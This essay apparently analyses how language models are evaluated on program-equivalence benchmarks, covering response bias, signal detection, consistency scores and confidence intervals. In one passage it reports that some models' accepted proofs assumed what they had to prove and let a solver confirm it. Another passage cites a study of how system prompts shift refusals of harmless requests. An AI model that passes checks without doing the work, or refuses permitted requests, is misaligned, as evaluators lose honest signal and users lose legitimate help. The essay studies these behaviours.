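The cells are easier to interpret as the share of pairs that a model calls equivalent, which for inequivalent pairs is 100% minus the accuracy. The top model calls 75% of the similar pairs equivalent and 25% of the dissimilar ones, and this 50-point gap measures how much appearance affects its answers. The gap is zero for the other three models. The model that answers "inequivalent" when uncertain calls only 25% of all pairs equivalent, although half of them are. This interpretation works only on a decoupled set.

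### Response bias in EquiBench

For two of EquiBench's categories, Li and colleagues published accuracy split by label, with 200 pairs under each. Five of their 17 models show how much the overall figure hides:

| Model | CUDA, equivalent | CUDA, inequivalent | Assembly, equivalent | Assembly, inequivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 27.5% | 90.5% | 69.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.5% | 93.0% | 44.0% | 94.5% |
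| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% | 62.0% | 49.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 99.0% | 68.5% | 62.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.5% | 62.0% | 87.0% | 60.5% |

GPT-4o's overall accuracy on CUDA was 49.5%, close to random guessing, because it called nearly every pair inequivalent and got every equivalent pair wrong. On assembly it leaned slightly toward calling pairs equivalent, so a bias measured on one kind of program may not carry over to another.

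Other benchmarks show the same thing. In SCRBench, Saghatchian and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano was right on 11.64% of equivalent pairs and 99.33% of inequivalent ones. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* reports that Mistral 7B scored 51% on EquiBench's contest submissions. On pairs of human-written programs in the same language, the model recognised all the equivalent pairs and only 2% to 3% of the inequivalent ones.

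### Sensitivity and bias

A model that misses most equivalent pairs may be unable to tell them from non-equivalent pairs, or it may tell them apart fairly well but need a lot of evidence before it answers "equivalent". Splitting the results by label doesn't show which is true. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people judge faint sights and sounds, separates these possibilities. It assumes that each pair produces some amount of evidence for equivalence, and that the model answers "equivalent" whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

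Two numbers summarise the answers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of equivalent pairs that the model calls equivalent, and F is the share of inequivalent pairs that it calls equivalent. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The *sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for equivalent and inequivalent pairs, in standard deviations. It is 0 for a model that can't tell the two kinds of pair apart. The bias, c, is how far the threshold is from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means that the model is biased towards answering "inequivalent".

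For o3-mini on CUDA, H is 0.275 and F is 1 − 0.905 = 0.095. Their z values are −0.60 and −1.31, so d′ = 0.71 and c = 0.95. On assembly, H is 0.695 and F is 0.005, with z values of 0.51 and −2.58, so d′ = 3.09 and c = 1.03. The model's bias towards answering "inequivalent" was about the same in both categories, but it distinguished equivalent from inequivalent pairs far better in assembly.

| Model and category | Accuracy | d′ | c |
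|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, CUDA | 59.0% | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CUDA | 62.3% | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| o3-mini, assembly | 84.5% | 3.09 | 1.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3, assembly | 69.2% | 1.45 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B, assembly | 73.8% | 1.39 | −0.43 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more accurate than o3-mini on CUDA, and Mistral 7B is more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 on assembly. In both comparisons, the two models have nearly equal sensitivity, and the less accurate one is more biased. If the evidence is normally distributed, a model with a neutral threshold would score Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the inverse of z. With a neutral threshold, o3-mini would score about 64% on CUDA and 94% on assembly, so bias lowered its accuracy by roughly 5 points on CUDA and 9 on assembly.

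### What can distort d′ and c

d′ on CUDA depends on which inequivalent pairs the benchmark contains. Many of these pairs combine programs from different calculations, so a model can reject them on appearance. With subtler faults, such as the deleted synchronisation commands that o3-mini overlooked, F would probably rise, and if it reached 27.5%, d′ would be 0. The gap between 0.71 and 3.09 therefore depends on the test pairs as well as on how well the model understands the two languages.

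Comparing c across categories also needs care. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that on a benchmark with yes/no labels, c is relative to that benchmark's own mix of examples. If c is near 1 on both CUDA and assembly, the model leans about equally far from each category's midpoint, but it doesn't necessarily apply the same standard of evidence to both.

Their study, which asked models whether using a tool would help in some situation, also shows that part of a bias can come from the question's wording. They reversed the question for 16 models, for instance by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. Four of the models had seemed reluctant to act but mainly preferred to answer "No". The other twelve stayed reluctant under either wording. A designer can run the same check on program pairs by asking both "Do these programs do the same thing?" and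 "Is there an input on which these programs differ?"

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that system prompts changed c more than d′ for refusals, counting a refused harmful request as a hit and a refused harmless one as a false alarm. Similarly, if a new prompt raises a model's accuracy on an equivalence benchmark, it may only have moved the model's threshold.

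The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally spread out for both kinds of pair. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions, and the assumption failed for all of them. When the spreads differ, d′ changes with the threshold, so using it to compare a cautious model with a permissive one is only approximate. If the model gives a probability of equivalence, a designer can instead calculate how often a random equivalent pair gets a higher probability than a random inequivalent one. This is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't require a threshold or assume that the evidence is normally distributed.

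Rates of 0 and 1 cause a more practical problem, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. The usual remedy, the *log-linear correction*, adds 0.5 to the number of "equivalent" answers and 1 to the number of pairs under each label. This gives finite values but can't add information. On CUDA, GPT-4o mini answered "equivalent" for one equivalent pair and no inequivalent pairs, which gives a corrected d′ of 0.37. GPT-4o gave that answer for no equivalent pairs and two inequivalent pairs, which gives −0.57, so the apparent difference in ability depends on three of the two models' 800 answers.

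### Sensitivity in the four-cell design

On a decoupled set, d′ and c computed over all pairs are the same for a model that judges purely by appearance and one that tosses a coin. Both models label half of the equivalent pairs and half of the inequivalent pairs as equivalent, so each has a d′ and c of 0.

Calculating d′ and c separately for similar and dissimilar pairs distinguishes a model that judges by appearance from one that tosses a coin. With 50 pairs in each cell, the model that judges by appearance has a d′ of 0 in both groups, but its c is about −2.3 for similar pairs and 2.3 for dissimilar ones. The coin tosser's c is near 0 in both. A model that reasons about meaning should have a high d′ and about the same c in both groups.

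On the conflicting pairs alone, a model that relies on surface features has a negative d′. Response bias can't make d′ negative, because it shifts the threshold for all items alike. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a negative d′ in models asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The models' internal signals separated the two kinds of text well, but their answers often ranked the two kinds in the wrong order.

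### Consistency scores

Another way to stop a biased model from earning easy points is to group related items and give credit only if the model answers all of them correctly. Gardner and colleagues define *contrast consistency* this way for their contrast sets. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) gives the example of one question asking whether Marsilea or Brabejum is the genus with more species and another asking which has fewer. A model that has only learned to connect "Marsilea" with "more" can get one of them right, but not both.

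For an equivalence benchmark, a group could be two pairs made from the same program, one equivalent and one inequivalent, where the programs in each pair look equally similar. A larger group could have one pair from each of the four cells.

| Method of answering | Accuracy | Both of two pairs right | All four cells right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "equivalent" | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Judging by appearance | 50% | 0% | 0% |
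| Tossing a coin | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |

All three methods have the same accuracy, but the two that follow a fixed rule score zero on consistency. This works only if each group contains pairs with different labels. If every pair in a group is equivalent, a model that always answers "equivalent" has perfect consistency on that group.

When a score requires several correct comparisons, the probability of earning it by chance isn't always the product of the probabilities for each comparison. *Winoground* (2022) tests models that match images with text. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order, and the model rates all four combinations of image and caption. It earns the *text score* if it rates the right caption higher for each image, the *image score* if it rates the right image higher for each caption, and the *group score* if it earns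 both. Random ratings earn the text score and the image score a quarter of the time each, but they earn the group score a sixth of the time rather than a sixteenth, because both scores use the same four ratings.

The group score requires the two correct combinations to have the two highest ratings. Any of six possible pairs from the four combinations could rank highest, so chance is 1/6, as *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) states.

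Real models can do worse than that. In *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), CLIP gets a text score of 31.25%, an image score of 11% and a group score of 8.75%. A model that rates the same image higher for both captions can't earn the image score on that item, and doing this often would explain an image score below 25%.

A consistency score also depends on accuracy. In groups of two, a model that gets 75% of the pairs right can have a consistency as low as 50%, if it never misses both pairs in a group, or as high as 75%, if it gets both right or both wrong in every group. Random mistakes would give about 56%. The 2023 paper recommends comparing a consistency score with the scores possible at the same accuracy.

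In the Winograd results of Elazar and colleagues, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 89.7% and got both twins right in 79.4% of pairs, the lowest share possible at that accuracy (100 − 2 × 10.3). If both figures cover the same sentences, RoBERTa never missed both twins, and in every pair it failed, it chose the same noun for both, as a model that ignored the changed word would.

Wrong labels lower the maximum score more when items are scored in groups than when they are scored individually. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, about 19% of groups of four contain at least one wrong label, so a perfect reasoner could score no more than about 81%.

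### Humanity's First Exam

Consistency can also mean getting the same question right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) measured both kinds together. It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that have changes such as new names, reordered clauses or a different layout.

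Every model answered each question six times. If c of the six answers are right (a count here, unrelated to the bias c), the chance that four answers picked from the six are all right is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

The model answers each of a family's four questions six times. A question with n right answers scores C(n, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. That score is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. The family's score is the product of its four question scores, which is the chance that 16 answers, four picked at random from each question's six, are all right. One mistake in the 24 answers lowers the family's score from 1 to 1/3.

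The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single tries and averaged 85.8% on the stricter family score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The family score also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the family score.

Small error rates compound, but by less than they would if errors were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If each of 16 answers had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would get all 16 right about 70% of the time. It scored 92.4% because its mistakes fell mostly on a few questions that it got wrong on every try. Averaged across all 18 models, about half the shortfall from 100% came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

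Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were building the test, so the scores probably understate reliability on everyday questions. The scores also have no matching figure for people. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, but each tried a question only once and none saw the variants.

Equivalence benchmarks need repeated runs too. On pairs of human-written programs, o4-mini gave different verdicts across three identical runs for 162 of 900 pairs (18%). Counting a question as solved if any of several tries succeeds is almost useless for yes/no questions, because random guessing gets at least one of four tries right 94% of the time.

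### Uncertainty

A score from a limited number of pairs is an estimate. The usual 95% interval for an accuracy p measured on n separate pairs is roughly:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

When accuracy is near 50%, its 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points either way for 200 pairs and 14 points for 50 pairs. A benchmark with 200 pairs in total, 50 in each cell, can therefore detect a model's strong reliance on surface features but not a mild one. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many pairs.

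Close to 0% or 100%, the *Wilson interval* is more accurate, because it is lopsided and never goes past either end. For o3-mini on EquiBench it gives:

| Category | Equivalent pairs | Inequivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 27.5% (21.8% to 34.1%) | 90.5% (85.6% to 93.8%) |
| Assembly | 69.5% (62.8% to 75.5%) | 99.5% (97.2% to 99.9%) |

Sensitivity (d′) also has an interval, which a standard approximation puts at about 0.4 to 1.0 for o3-mini on CUDA and about 2.4 to 3.8 on assembly. The difference between the two categories is clear, but the difference between o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on CUDA (0.71 against 0.62) could easily be noise. The assembly interval is wide because o3-mini made only one mistake on the inequivalent pairs, so one more or one fewer would change d′ noticeably.

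All these intervals assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs made from the same program or sentence usually aren't. A model that misreads a program is likely to fail on several of its edited copies. A common correction divides the number of pairs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per source and ρ is the correlation between results on pairs from the same source.

SCRBench's test subset has 4,500 pairs made from at most 418 programs, or about 11 pairs each. Among the 12 best models in *Humanity's First Exam*, the correlation within families was 0.09 to 0.20. If SCRBench had a correlation of 0.2, its 4,500 pairs would be equivalent to about 1,500 independent ones, and the true intervals would be about 1.7 times as wide as the simple formula gives. CETBench is more extreme, since its thousands of easy test pairs come from only 8 contest problems.

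A *clustered bootstrap* takes care of this without a guess at the correlation:

1. List the source items, and keep all the pairs made from each one together.
2. Draw sources at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original list.
3. Calculate the score on all their pairs, counting a source twice if it came up twice.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

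Kelly and colleagues resampled whole families, and Laubrock kept each human text together with every AI text derived from it. The same procedure works for a cell's accuracy, d′ or a consistency score. To compare two models, a designer should calculate the difference between their scores within each resample, because both models were tested on the same pairs and tend to make errors on the same ones.

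The bootstrap fails when a model gets everything right, because every resample also scores 100% and the interval has no width. Kelly and colleagues used the Wilson interval for those results. For a model that solved all 136 families on at least one try, that interval runs from 97.3% to 100%.

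## What a pass or a failure shows about reasoning

Even a precise score doesn't show how a model reached its answers. When a model succeeds on conflicting pairs, some researchers infer that it reasons about meaning, and when a model fails, others infer that it doesn't. Both arguments are logically valid, but each relies on a premise that is often false.

### The argument from a pass

The argument runs like this:

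1. A model that judges by surface similarity gets conflicting pairs wrong.
2. This model gets conflicting pairs right.
3. So it doesn't judge by surface similarity.
4. A model that doesn't judge by surface similarity reasons about meaning.
5. So this model reasons about meaning.

The first three lines of the argument hold, but the fourth fails because surface similarity is only one of many shortcuts. A pass rules out only the shortcuts that the test set controls for. In SeqCoBench, for example, a rule that answers "inequivalent" whenever exactly one token differs gets nearly all the conflicting pairs right.

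Bayes' rule shows how much a pass is worth. Suppose you start with three equally likely explanations of a model's behaviour. It may reason about meaning, it may compare surfaces, or it may be a flip-spotter, which answers "inequivalent" whenever it finds a changed operator. Suppose also that the reasoner and the flip-spotter each pass a test built from flipped operators 90% of the time, and the surface matcher never does. After a pass:

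P(reasoner | pass) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0 + 0.9) = 50%

The first pass raises the probability of a reasoner from 33% to 50%, entirely by eliminating the surface matcher. More tests of the same kind would leave it at 50%. A better choice is a test in which the same flip, such as changing `>` to `>=`, is harmless in one program and harmful in another. If the flip-spotter passes that test 10% of the time, a second pass raises the probability of a reasoner to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%.

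No number of passes proves the fourth line, because nobody can list every shortcut in advance. Varied passes do make the alternatives less plausible. A rule that works across flipped signs, harmless flips, reordered loops and unrelated algorithms has to track much of what programs do, and it becomes hard to say why that isn't reasoning about them.

### The argument from a failure

The opposite argument is shorter:

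1. A model that reasons about meaning gets conflicting pairs right.
2. This model gets many of them wrong.
3. So it doesn't reason about meaning.

A model that reasons about meaning can still fail a test for other reasons, so a failure doesn't prove that a model isn't reasoning. Suppose a model is equally likely to be a reasoner or a surface matcher, and a surface matcher always fails. If a reasoner fails a fair test 10% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model is a reasoner from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or 9%. If the test instead uses 500-line programs and requires one-word answers, a reasoner might fail 70% of the time, and a failure would lower the probability only to 41%.

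Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, extends to machines the distinction between competence and performance that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew for people. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys, but they also stare longer at puppet shows in which objects float unsupported, so the dropping may reflect poor motor control rather than ignorance of gravity.

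Anyone can use this distinction to excuse any failure, but researchers can check the excuse by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak English, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the underlying capacity.

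*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term *auxiliary oversight* for the mistake of always treating a failed test as proof of a missing ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that researchers may apply a double standard, ignoring people's slips while counting those of models.

Four obstacles matter most for equivalence tests:

| Obstacle | How a reasoner can still fail | How to check |
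|---|---|---|
| Answer format | It must answer in one word, or it breaks a formatting rule | Let it write out its working, and ask again after a formatting error |
| Ambiguous definition | It answers correctly under another definition of "equivalent" | State the definition and settle the borderline cases |
| Length | It loses track in a long program | Make the same edits in short programs |
| Limited thinking | It runs out of space before it reaches an answer | Raise the limit and count the unfinished answers |

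A model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required form when asked about someone's false belief, but still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

Ambiguous definitions and wrong labels can both cause a benchmark to mark a model's correct answer about the programs as wrong. Kachroo and colleagues' findings imply that a perfect reasoner would score only 72% on EquiBench's pairs of contest submissions.

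Many authors nevertheless read failures as a lack of understanding. Wei and colleagues concluded that models "are not grounded in program semantics" because the models' answers on EquiBench followed surface similarity. The standard prompt allowed only "Yes" or "No", which restricted the answer format and left no room for written reasoning. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning instead, accuracy went from 65.0% to 63.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 62.2% to 60.2% for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length under either prompt, went from 71.5% to 71.9%. So the one-word format doesn't explain those failures, although input length and wrong labels might explain some of them.

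### Three questions about the same edits

The same instruction made a large difference in SCRBench, which Saghatchian and colleagues described in October 2026. They edited 418 short Python functions using a catalogue of nine edits, of which four break a program and five preserve its behaviour. Each pair contains one to five edits, and each inequivalent pair contains exactly one that breaks the program. From 67,658 such pairs they drew a test set of 4,500, with 450 equivalent and 450 inequivalent pairs for each number of edits. Five models then answered three questions:

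- Are the two programs equivalent? (all 4,500 pairs)
- Which edit from the catalogue changed the behaviour? (the 2,250 inequivalent pairs)
- Which edits, in which order, turn one program into the other? (all 4,500 pairs)

| Model | Equivalent or not | Responsible edit | Responsible edit, pairs with five edits | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.69% | 93.47% | 92.00% | 26.82% |
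| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.16% | 97.07% | 98.22% | 39.27% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.71% | 54.44% | 34.89% | 25.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.93% | 22.67% | 3.33% | 3.09% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.49% | 61.07% | 44.22% | 19.96% |

Mistral-Small scored well on equivalence but often failed to identify the edit that made a pair inequivalent. On the 900 pairs with five edits, it gave 827 correct verdicts, so it must have recognised at least 377 of the 450 inequivalent pairs. It named the responsible edit in only 157 of those 450, so in at least 220 pairs it gave the right verdict but named the wrong edit. The catalogue and the answer format can't be the main cause, because the model answered 94% correctly when the pair contained only one edit.

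Naming the edit doesn't require full understanding either, because a model that finds the flipped operator or truth value can look it up in the catalogue without working out its effect. GPT-OSS-120B's score of 97.07% therefore shows that it can tell a breaking flip from a harmless rename or inserted statement, but not that it knows what the broken program returns.

The low scores on whole sequences are harder to interpret, because the final program sometimes gives no usable evidence of the order of the edits. In the paper's example, one edit flips a comparison, one swaps its operands, and one inserts a block that never runs. If the block goes in last, its unused variable gets the name `cursor_scale`. If the operand swap comes after the block, the variable gets the name `token_depth`. The rest of the program is the same either way. The generator picks the name using a hash of the program when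 it inserts the block, and the prompt doesn't explain the hash.

A perfect reasoner given `cursor_scale` would find three orders consistent with the code, but the benchmark accepts only two of them. For `token_depth`, it accepts only one of the same three. Every pair with five edits contains at least one insertion, and no model reconstructed more than 1.11% of those sequences. Ambiguity in the question accounts for some of that failure. Saghatchian and colleagues treat the task as a frontier that the strongest models haven't reached, but the highest attainable score is probably well below 100%.

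### What a prompt can hide

Saghatchian and colleagues tried four prompts on Qwen3-235B. Asking the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy on equivalence from 88.02% to 99.60%, and on naming the responsible edit from 43.51% to 93.51%. For pairs with five edits, accuracy on naming the responsible edit rose from 18.22% to 91.33%. A researcher who had tried only the one-word prompt would have concluded that the model couldn't tell which edits matter. The instruction made almost no difference on whole sequences (25.42% against 27.93%), as one would expect if the prompt lacks the necessary information.

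The contrast with EquiBench probably comes from the programs being compared. Those in SCRBench are a few lines long, so a model can list the differences and judge them one at a time. That method works badly on two CUDA programs of several hundred lines whose loops a compiler has restructured. The models also differ, since the EquiBench experiment used systems from 2024 and Qwen3-235B dates from 2025.

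GPT-4.1-nano's low equivalence score needs a different explanation, because the model mostly answered "inequivalent". The prompt included one solved example, whose answer was "NO". Without it, the model recognised 31.16% of the equivalent pairs instead of 11.64%, and its overall accuracy rose from 55.49% to 64.69%, so the example accounts for part of the failure. With the example, the model's signal-detection sensitivity was about 1.3, enough for roughly 74% accuracy if it had had no bias towards either answer.

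The team limited each response to 4,000 tokens and marked as wrong any answer its software couldn't read, so a model that reasons at great length could lose points without misjudging a program.

### Proofs instead of verdicts

A verdict is easy to get right for bad reasons, which is why Wang and colleagues also asked for checkable proofs in their November 2026 study of 200 equivalent pairs. The table combines the study's two languages:

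| Model | Right verdict | First proof accepted | Malformed first proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 94% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | 38% |

Across all models, there were 377 tasks out of 1,000 on which a model gave the right verdict but no acceptable proof.

Qwen scored 97% on verdicts, which might reflect either understanding or a habit of answering "equivalent". GPT-6-Luna scored 78.5% and wrongly called more than a fifth of the pairs inequivalent, so it at least lacks that habit.

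An accepted proof guarantees that the claim is true, but the model may not have derived it. The format lets a model leave a step as an assumption, which an automatic solver then checks. In 38 of GPT-6-Luna's 81 accepted first proofs and 50 of Qwen's 80, the model derived nothing itself. In effect, it assumed what it had to prove, and the solver confirmed it. Wang's team kept only pairs whose equivalence the solver could confirm, so a model that did this every time should pass almost every task. If the set included some inequivalent pairs, the solver would reject the assumption for those pairs.

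Wang's team guards against this by measuring how much of each proof the model derives. On 146 tasks where both GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna eventually produced accepted proofs, assumptions covered 6.61% of the program statements in Sol's proofs and 76.62% in Luna's. Both models passed these tasks, but only Sol derived the proof for most of the statements. The solver unrolls loops only a limited number of times, so an assumption that passes its check is not proven for every input.

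Some failures in the same table are weak evidence about reasoning. Opus 5.5 broke the proof format in 29% of its first attempts. After feedback from the checkers, its acceptance rate rose from 54.5% to 97.5%. Across all models, 126 of the 170 proofs that the software couldn't read at first were eventually accepted. The feedback also covered failed steps and false claims, so the improvement doesn't come from formatting alone, and the higher rate measures the model and the checker together.

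Other failures do concern the argument. In 161 of GPT-6-Luna's first proofs, the solver confirmed every claim that the model had assumed, but in 23 of those a link between claims was false. Usually the model had proved something true about one part of the programs that wasn't enough for the next part. Following a program through one run is a different skill from explaining why two programs agree on every run. When Qwen had a specific input, it predicted the output of both programs correctly for more than 90% of the pairs, but it produced the fewest accepted first proofs.

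### Changing the rules of the language

The benchmarks so far change the program and keep the language fixed. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, do the opposite. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, gives a model a program in a small version of C together with formal rules that define what each operation does. The model has to predict the final value of every variable. The programs come with three sets of rules:

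- The usual rules, under which `5 + 3` gives 8.
- Swapped rules, in which familiar symbols trade meanings. Plus means minus, so `5 + 3` gives 2, and `<` means "greater than".
- The usual operations written in new symbols, taken from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script.

The swapped rules work like conflicting pairs, because the familiar reading of the program leads to the wrong answer. The new symbols are just as unfamiliar as a notation, but they don't mislead. Eleven models took the test. These are scores for short programs, with a median length of 19 lines:

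| Model | Usual rules | Swapped rules | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, answering directly | 25% | 5% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on the meanings they learned in training instead of the rules they are given. The evidence is good for QwQ 32B, which followed the formal rules when the symbols were new but almost never when the rules contradicted the meanings it had learned. Most models' failures can't be explained by an inability to read the rules, because in a preliminary test they matched rules to plain descriptions almost perfectly. Step-by-step reasoning corrected Llama's poor performance under the usual rules but didn't help under the swapped ones, so limited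 reasoning doesn't explain its failure under the swapped rules either.

However, the scores depended heavily on the notation. The team wrote the rules in two formal styles, and the table uses the more detailed one. Under the swapped rules, QwQ 32B scored 7% in that style and 71% in the other, with the same programs and the same swap. A model that could never override its habits wouldn't reach 71%. In this case the failure reflects an ability that the model has but doesn't apply reliably, which is close to what Firestone means by a performance limit.

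Program length lowers scores on its own. On randomly generated programs with a median of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% under the usual rules, where symbols keep their ordinary meanings. Swapping the rules lowered its score to 39%, although the same swap had lowered it by only a point on short programs. Long programs seem to make the old meanings harder to ignore, and a designer who tested only long programs could mistake this effect for an inability to follow new rules.

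The models were far worse at writing down every step of an execution than at predicting its result. A single wrong rule or intermediate state counted as a failure, and only four of the eleven models reproduced any execution completely. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 32% correct under the usual rules and 35% under the swapped ones. Its score didn't fall when the symbols changed meaning, so its failures can't be due to habits about what the symbols usually mean.

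These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Wang and colleagues ran a related experiment on newer models, using a language whose loops and `if` statements invert their conditions. GPT-6.1-Sol correctly predicted both programs' outputs for 99% of pairs in that language and Opus 5.5 for 93%, compared with 100% and 96% in the language with ordinary conditions. This test is milder than swapping operators because the inverted statements had new names (`if_in` and `while_in`), which signal that something has changed.

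### Two kinds of process, or a matter of degree

Both arguments depend on the assumption that a model either reasons or matches patterns. Some authors defend that division. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) lists evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning flexibly. For example, models that learn "A is B" often fail to conclude "B is A", and small changes in format can drastically alter accuracy.

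Højer (2025) argues in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that apparent reasoning in a language model's output reflects statistical regularities, with no logical mechanism behind it and no guarantee of consistency. The paper's reason is that a model is a fixed function from the text so far to probabilities for the next token.

Describing a model as a fixed function from text to the next token doesn't settle the question, because the description also fits a program that reads a limited amount of text, simulates both functions in it, compares the results and prints its verdict one token at a time. Whether a model does anything similar depends on how it computes the next token. The point about guarantees is stronger. When Wang's team asked models to judge individual claims from their own proofs, the models accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the solver refuted.

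People also make reasoning errors that depend on a scenario's details. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios. One asked whether coffee on the table gets warmer or colder when someone turns on the stove, and 79% of the people said colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, also on the table, fewer than 1% said colder. One might defend the majority, since people who turn on a stove near a stew are usually about to heat it. The models made many of the same errors. When a second group of people saw questions again, they tended to repeat their mistakes, so inattention isn't a full explanation.

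Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that if sensitivity to irrelevant content disqualifies a system from reasoning, it disqualifies people too. They suggest that both people and language models ordinarily reason about everyday events by pattern matching. This view still allows for competence in Firestone's sense, since, as they acknowledge, people who are misled by irrelevant content can step back and see that they were wrong.

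They also examined some of the models' *attention heads*, the components that move information between words. Some heads responded mainly to the relation in a scenario, such as "north of", and others mainly to its content, such as whether the object to the north was a painting or a mountain. Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the match between the models' answers and people's much more than switching off the relation-sensitive heads did. The same model contains both kinds of head, which fits a difference of degree better than a division into two separate kinds of system.

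A designer can test how widely a model's judgement holds under changes that shouldn't affect it, such as a new variable name, a longer program or a different notation for the rules. QwQ 32B follows swapped rules in one notation but not in another, so it can follow the rules, but its ability is narrow.

The strongest systems, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, got 90% and 87% of the everyday questions right, compared with 71% for people. Their answers resembled people's less because the systems avoided common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan leave open whether these two systems have an abstract model of the situation or just better patterns.
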